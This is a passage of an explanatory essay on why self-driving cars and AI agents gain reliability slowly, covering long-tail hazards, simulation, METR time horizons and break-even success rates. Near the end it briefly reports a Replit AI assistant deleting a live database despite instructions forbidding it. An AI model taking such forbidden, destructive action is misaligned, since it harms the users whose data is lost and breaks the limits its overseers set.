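On the other hand, one repair can fix several hazards, and the formula doesn't account for this. Suppose that in the long-tail example, hazards come in families of ten with similar frequencies, and that fixing one fixes the whole family. The failure rate then drops by a factor of about three (√10), the same gain as from ten times as much driving. But the next tenfold improvement still takes a hundred times as many miles. That would change only if each repair covered larger and larger families as the hazards became rarer.

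Neural networks generalise in this way, unlike Hutter's memorising program, but his long-tail formula can still apply to them on some tasks. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) trained networks on artificial data with a few common features and many rare ones. When the networks sorted examples into classes, their errors fell at the rate that Hutter's formula gives, after a long early phase. When they predicted the next item in a sequence, the frequency of the features did not change the long-run rate at which errors fell.

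### Training that rewards average error

Engineers usually train a network to reduce its average error over a large set of examples, and rare scenes barely affect an average. Imagine that 1 scene in 10,000 is rare, and that the network's error is 0.1 on ordinary scenes and 10 on rare ones:

gain from halving the error on rare scenes = 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0005

gain from cutting the error on ordinary scenes by 1% = 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001

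Cutting the error in ordinary driving by 1% lowers the average error twice as much as halving the error in the rare scenes. Some dangers may not appear in the data. Koopman compares severe crashes to the Powerball jackpot, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million, so records of a million tickets would probably not include a jackpot winner.

Video generators have a similar problem. They learn to predict clean patches from noisy ones, and an extra finger might cover only a thousandth of the picture. A slightly better sky could lower the average error more than a correct hand, although viewers would care far more about the hand.

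Engineers can train the network on rare scenes more often or give more weight to errors in those scenes. But a network trained on too many construction closures may raise more false alarms on the road.

Dolgov described another limit of ordinary training in a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Waymo's researchers once took a model that handles images and text and trained it to output paths for a car instead of words. It drove well in normal conditions but was "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. Waymo found that copying recorded drivers wasn't enough, so it also has its software practise in simulation and rewards it for good driving, a method called reinforcement learning.

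This explanation is plausible for both technologies but incomplete. If training models to minimize average error were the only obstacle, companies could remove most of the remaining failures by changing the mix of training examples, and Waymo already does much more than that.

### New roads and a changing world

The long-tail formula describes a fixed set of roads, but companies keep adding new ones. Waymo began its commercial driverless service in 2020 in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of low to medium complexity, and later added dense city centres and freeways. In the interview, Dolgov said the company was preparing for London, Tokyo and winter weather. A more capable neural network isn't enough for snow, which also requires heated sensors, a way to keep them clean and better control on slippery roads.

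Expansion can make the overall failure rate worse even if the cars improve everywhere. For example, a fleet might fail once every million miles on familiar roads and once every 20,000 miles on new ones. If 5% of its driving moves to the new roads, the average becomes:

0.95 ÷ 1,000,000 + 0.05 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 1 failure per 290,000 miles

This fleet fails about three and a half times as often as before, although it hasn't become worse on any road. The same problem arises when makers of video generators move from short silent clips to longer ones with speech.

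Familiar roads change too. Koopman's list of things a driver has to know includes Halloween, the first day of school and the custom of reserving a parking space with a chair. In the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, he wrote that every change to the environment could invalidate earlier experience.

If new hazards keep appearing, the failure rate can stop falling even while engineers keep finding and fixing faults. Suppose that each year engineers halve the rate, but new roads and changes to old ones add one failure per 10 million miles. The rate settles at two failures per 10 million miles, because halving it removes one and the new hazards add one back.

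Failures also become more visible as fleets grow. Koopman is right that larger fleets will encounter more unusual cases, but the number of failures can rise while the rate per mile falls.

### Errors that people won't accept

People may also demand higher reliability than a comparison with human drivers suggests. California barred Waymo from its freeways although the incursions into work zones hadn't injured anyone. Russell Ong, a product manager at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with a 99.9% standard, but carmakers have learned that the standard is closer to 99.997%. The higher standard allows about one failure for every 33 allowed at 99.9%.

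A low tolerance for strange errors can be reasonable. When a person misjudges a gap in traffic, other drivers understand what happened and can guess how often it will happen again. When a self-driving car drives between cones into a work zone, nobody outside the company knows what else it might misread, and thousands of other cars have the same software. In a film, viewers may forgive a shaky camera but not a sixth finger, because it reveals that the scene is generated.

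The evidence that low tolerance for errors slows progress is mostly anecdotal. Karpathy mentioned public attitudes, law and insurance only briefly, along with people who put traffic cones on Waymos. Waymo was providing about half a million rides a week by the spring of 2026, so many passengers evidently accept the remaining errors. In any case, low tolerance only explains why companies need another nine of reliability, not why it is hard to reach.

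### The case for a shorter tail

Optimists argue that the past decade is a poor guide because engineers spent much of it building abilities that newer models already have. Patel put this to Karpathy. A model trained on huge amounts of text and images has some ability to interpret a person waving a car down another road, even if nobody trained it for that scene. Using such a model somewhere new might then be more like moving a robotaxi service to another city than repeating the decade. Karpathy agreed that the models generalise better but doubted that this ability came entirely without extra work, since they still make mistakes and have many gaps.

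Waymo's expansion offers some support for the optimists. Dolgov said the company took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to carrying public riders in four cities. In early 2026 it opened four new cities in one day. He also described a car that slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, which he hadn't thought it could do. Its lidar had picked up a faint reflection of the person's moving feet from under the bus, and the software had inferred that someone was probably there. This is a single example chosen by the company. The new cities are stronger evidence, although more money and staff also make it easier to expand.

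Simulation lets engineers test the software on rare events without waiting for them to happen on the road. The simplest kind replays recorded traffic, so the other vehicles don't react to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for closed-loop simulation, in which they do. If the car brakes for a vehicle that cuts across three lanes, the simulated traffic behind it has to brake too. A separate AI system, the Critic, flags bad driving in simulated and real miles, and engineers use what it finds to retrain the software.

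Waymo also has a world model, a program that generates realistic driving scenes. According to Summify, it uses technology from Google DeepMind and lets engineers control what happens in a scene. They could presumably add fog, a fallen tree or a horse to an ordinary junction. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that use generative AI to find and correct rare failures, though this too is a company's account of its own product.

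If simulation let engineers remove 90% of all hazard types, however rare, the failure rate would drop tenfold. In the long-tail example, the same improvement without simulation would take a hundred times as much driving. If each new simulator removed 90% of the remaining hazards, each additional nine of reliability would take one new simulator, much as in Karpathy's rule.

Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation only tests things somebody has thought of. Generated scenes weaken this objection, because a program can combine features in ways no engineer listed. But the program, like the driving software, learns from recordings, and video generators can fail badly on speeds and sizes outside their training range. A simulator with the same gaps as the driving software would not reveal them.

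Cars can also avoid some failures without identifying the hazard. Waymo uses a separate safety system to check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. This system can reject a path that would hit a fallen object even if the software can't tell what the object is. It is less useful if the sensors miss the object or the software misreads a sign. A car can also request help from remote staff, but only if its software detects its own uncertainty, and Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

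Companies disagree about how much advances in AI will help. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo also says simulation can't replace driverless miles, which reveal situations that simulations and human supervisors mask. This is a significant admission from a company that simulates so much driving, but the argument also favours Waymo, which has the most driverless miles. Axios concluded that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

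Dolgov sees no gaps in the core technology, though he expects more work to adapt and validate it for new places. Koopman thinks catching enough rare cases is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because Koopman doubts that cars can handle rare cases without human help, and Waymo's service includes remote staff.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

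Published crash rates can't settle whether improvement follows the square-root rule. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, after well over 100 million miles. By June 2026, after 271.3 million miles, Waymo reported about 20 times fewer. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold advantage at 100 million miles would become a 16-fold one at 271.3 million. But the June figure is based on only three crashes, so it would also fit much faster improvement or none.

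Injury crashes are more numerous. Under the square-root rule, total failures grow with the square root of the mileage, so the months from April to June 2026 should have had this share of Waymo's injury crashes:

1 − √(220.6 ÷ 271.3) ≈ 10%

That is about 18 of 182, but the actual number was roughly 27. This doesn't refute the long-tail explanation. Many of these crashes are caused by other drivers, whose faults Waymo's engineers can't remove. The software had also learned from years of testing before its first driverless mile, so its learning curve didn't start at zero.

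Novikov shows that a power-law curve, in which each tenfold gain takes a fixed multiple of the miles, can come from either a long tail of unequal hazards or a set of equally common hazards that become harder to master as the learner improves. Even a perfect curve therefore wouldn't identify the cause. If the cause is a long tail, a company should look for more of the rare hazards, but if hazards are getting harder to master, it needs better ways to handle the ones it has already found.

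Incident records would help more than crash rates. If the main problem is a long tail, most failures should be of kinds the fleet has never encountered. If repairs are failing, the same kinds should recur, as they did in Waymo's freeway work zones. An analyst would need to define the categories in advance, because almost any incident can look new if described in enough detail.

Companies could also estimate how much of the tail remains from their own logs. Hutter notes that his formula matches one that statisticians use to estimate the chance of discovering a new species. In the driving version, the failure rate from hazards that no car has met is approximately:

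hazard types that the fleet has met exactly once ÷ miles driven

In the long-tail example, the fleet would have met about 28 hazard types exactly once after a million miles. That implies that hazards the fleet hasn't yet met would cause 28 failures per million miles, or one every 35,700 miles, as in the table. The company would have to keep recording encounters with a hazard after fixing it, since a hazard that the cars now handle well would otherwise seem to have occurred only once.

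To test the claims about simulation, a company could freeze its software and its library of simulated scenes, then drive for several months. Outside reviewers would check how many of the new road failures the simulator had already produced. The higher the share, the more the result would support the optimists over Koopman's objection. Reviewers could also test whether larger models apply what they learned in one city to the next by comparing failures over the first million miles in each new city. If the models are reducing rare failures, each city should start with fewer failures than the one before, after allowing for weather, traffic and the number of remote staff.

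## Applying the lesson to other AI systems

Self-driving cars took many years to go from impressive demonstrations to paid service in a few cities, and people often cite this to argue that AI will be slow to take over other work. The argument is mostly about AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task in many steps.

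### The argument for a long delay

*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) argued that researchers score AI on its average performance, while a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance. In a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the best models get about 99.9% right. Nobody can measure much beyond that, because the test has only 10,000 images and a handful are ambiguous. If American drivers make 100 decisions per mile, their rate of about one death per 100 million miles means only one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Researchers trying to remove rare errors from a text generator had reached about 99.997% reliability, or three errors in 100,000.

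The gap is more than five orders of magnitude, but the two figures measure different things. Any misread digit counts as an error, while a driver's mistake counts only if somebody dies. If drivers misjudged one decision in 10,000 and one misjudgement in a million was fatal, the death rate would be the same. People make many mistakes at the wheel and usually have time to correct them. The post is still right that an average score of 99.9% can't show whether a system is safe enough to drive.

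In his interview with Patel, Karpathy predicted a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He said agents couldn't yet replace an intern because they didn't keep learning on the job and couldn't use a computer well enough. He based the ten-year estimate on his general experience of predictions in AI. Self-driving had shaped his intuitions, and he expected a similar gap between demonstration and product wherever failure can do great harm. That includes serious software, since one bug can expose millions of people's personal data, but he thought many other jobs might not carry that risk.

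Karpathy's forecast therefore combines missing abilities with missing reliability, and the history of self-driving is evidence mainly about reliability. If agents gained the abilities quickly, his ten-year estimate could be too long even if each additional nine of reliability took the same amount of work. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a later interview, concludes that working through agents now succeeds. It quotes him as saying he is "becoming a bottleneck" because he still has to decide what to build and why.

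### Replies to the argument

Waymo's first paid driverless service came about six years after Karpathy's faultless ride in Palo Alto, and driverless service in many cities came about twelve years after it. A car that can drive anywhere still doesn't exist. Anyone who predicts a similar delay for office work therefore has to specify which milestone they mean.

Many tasks also tolerate errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their work. They add that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Video generators are also useful despite their errors, since film-makers can discard bad takes.

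Software also has fewer physical delays. An agent can rerun a failed program within seconds, in an isolated copy where a failure hurts nobody, and a company can release an improved version without building any cars. But fast retries help only if there is a way to tell a good result from a bad one.

### Task lengths at different success rates

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has the most widely used data on how agents' success changes with the length of a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, and defines an agent's time horizon as the length at which it should succeed at a given rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works alone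 for two hours.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the model's time horizon was above 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for this decline. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps in a row and the agent had to get every one right. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any success rate *p* follows from the 50%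 horizon:

horizon at *p* = 50% horizon × ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is about two hours shorter than predicted, and the gap would be wider if the true 50% horizon were longer than 16 hours.

Two other curves can pass through both 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. One is the log-logistic curve, which METR uses. The other is a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task.

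| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Under all three curves, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes two working days would be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. But the last row is an extrapolation. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that favoured a Weibull curve with a falling failure rate. He noted that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, yet the 99% horizon was twenty times shorter under the Weibull. He called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

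METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks should take people eight hours or more, according to its January update (METR, 2026). The 80% figure isn't an independent check on Ord's model. METR (2026) explains in a separate note on the method's limits that the 50% and 80% horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

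The same note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. This agrees with the rule of three, by which 300 successes without a failure put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks would have to be faulty, because otherwise even a perfect agent would appear to fall short of 99%.

### Why agents fail on longer tasks

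Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of 40 hours for half of the tasks and 4 hours for the rest. An agent would fail on 28% of tasks in the first four hours, 22% of the remaining tasks in the next four, and 16% of those still remaining in the four after that. The rate seems to fall only because the agent has already failed on most of the hard tasks.

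Zhao's quick check for METR's type of curve is that if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, failure rates within a task could be constant, falling or rising. For Mythos Preview, the ratio is at most 0.19, so its curve is compatible with all three. Zhao also analysed repeated runs of the same tasks and found some evidence against a falling rate in older data, but that evidence depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

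How best to use an agent depends on why it fails. If failures accumulate with every step, dividing a long task into short ones with a check after each should help a great deal. If some tasks are beyond the model, it would be better to identify those and give them to people.

### How long the next nine might take

METR has found that horizons grow exponentially. With a doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Each further nine would take about two more years. The wait per nine is constant, as in Karpathy's rule, but its length depends on the doubling time:

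| Success rate on the same tasks | Wait after 50%, doubling every 7 months | Wait after 50%, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 99.99% | 7.4 years | 3.7 years |

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives roughly the faster pace for 2025. The same model therefore allows a delay nearly as long as that of self-driving cars, or half as long. It also assumes that the time horizon at 99.99% reliability grows as steadily as the one at 50%, which nobody has measured. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

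Forecasters disagree by years about when AI agents will reach even 80% reliability on long tasks. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median AI expert expected agents to succeed on eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, expected this by 2028. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that any agent could complete 80% of the time were 1.5 hours long, and that length had doubled before the survey closed.

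### Tasks that software can check

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the strongest case that software differs from driving. It considers software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. An AI agent first writes tests, then keeps changing its program until they pass. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a failed test reveals the mistake.

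Redwood estimated that by March 2026 the 50% horizon for these tasks was between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. In trials on two large software projects, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work after a person had spent an hour or two writing instructions. The programs had bugs and missing features, and the code was poor. These estimates come from one organisation, which didn't disclose the projects, so outsiders can't check them.

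Even here, Redwood thought the 90% horizon was much shorter, and expected it to be only hours or days by the end of 2026. The agents also had poor judgement about what to work on and often stopped too early. Testing lets agents complete far larger projects, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests leave out.

### Retries and repeated runs

If an agent has an even chance on every attempt and a perfect checker picks out any success, five attempts should be enough 97% of the time. But attempts at the same task aren't independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the share it completes within five attempts is:

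⅓ + ⅓ × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 66%

More retries would never raise this above two-thirds. A company might do better by giving GPT-5 only the kinds of task on which it always succeeded. But METR normally runs each task six times, and six successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 39%. Six successes are good evidence that the agent can do a task, but weak evidence that it will do so a thousand times in a row.

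Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two sets of tasks, one in customer service and one in general research. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task has the same overall success rate but scores only 0.36. The first agent is much easier to use because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

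Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose considerably. Some models also did worse after a harmless rewording of the instructions. But recent models judged their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, such as those on correct refunds. The slow improvement depends partly on how the researchers weighted their measures, and they used only 26 customer-service tasks and 165 research tasks. The results still suggest that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring the reliability that unsupervised work requires.

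### Deciding whether the comparison fits

Self-driving is a good guide to another use of AI if one failure is very costly, nobody can catch it in time, the cases vary widely and many copies share the same faults. The first two can be combined into a break-even success rate. Suppose that a success is worth *b*, an uncaught failure costs *h*, and checks miss a share *m* of failures:

break-even success rate = *mh* ÷ (*b* + *mh*)

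If a success saves $50 and a failure costs $5,000, an unchecked agent has to succeed 99% of the time to break even. If a reviewer catches 95% of failures before they do harm, an 83% success rate is enough, leaving aside the reviewer's pay. If a failure costs $5 million and nobody checks, the agent needs 99.999%. METR mentions in a note that some tasks need at least 98% success to be worth automating, which is the break-even rate when an uncaught failure costs 49 times as much as a success saves.

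But an average cost can be misleading. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, so anyone using the formula should calculate the worst plausible failure separately. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An approval step for deletions, or a recent backup, would have made that failure much less damaging without improving the model.

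A company can judge how varied its agent's cases are by counting the kinds the agent has met only once, as with road hazards. If new kinds keep turning up, a good test score is weak evidence of how the agent will perform next month. Results from one field also carry over poorly to another. METR found that time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

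The number of copies matters because a shared fault can affect all of them at once. Suppose that 10,000 firms use the same agent, and it issues one wrong refund a year at each. If the errors are independent, the agent's maker handles about 27 a day. If an update causes them all on one morning, the maker's staff must handle 10,000 at once, much as Waymo's remote staff faced a surge of requests during the San Francisco power cut. A check that normally catches 95% of errors may then catch a much smaller share, which would raise the break-even success rate.

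| Use | Cost of one failure | Check before harm | Variety of cases | Effect of a shared fault | Fit with self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting code for a programmer to review | Usually low | Review and tests | Wide | Reviewers may all miss the same bug | Weak |
| Replacing a program that has thorough tests | Low until release | Automatic tests | Limited by the specification | Every user gets the same bug | Weak before release, stronger after |
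| Issuing small refunds unattended | Low to moderate | Spending limits | Moderate | Many wrong payments at once | Partial |
| Changing live hospital records unattended | Possibly a life | Little, unless staff approve changes | Wide | Errors in many hospitals | Strong |

These ratings are rough and depend on how a company uses the agent. If the programmer in the first row stops reviewing the code and lets the agent release it directly, the same model needs a much higher success rate. Its record as an assistant isn't enough to show that it meets that higher rate.
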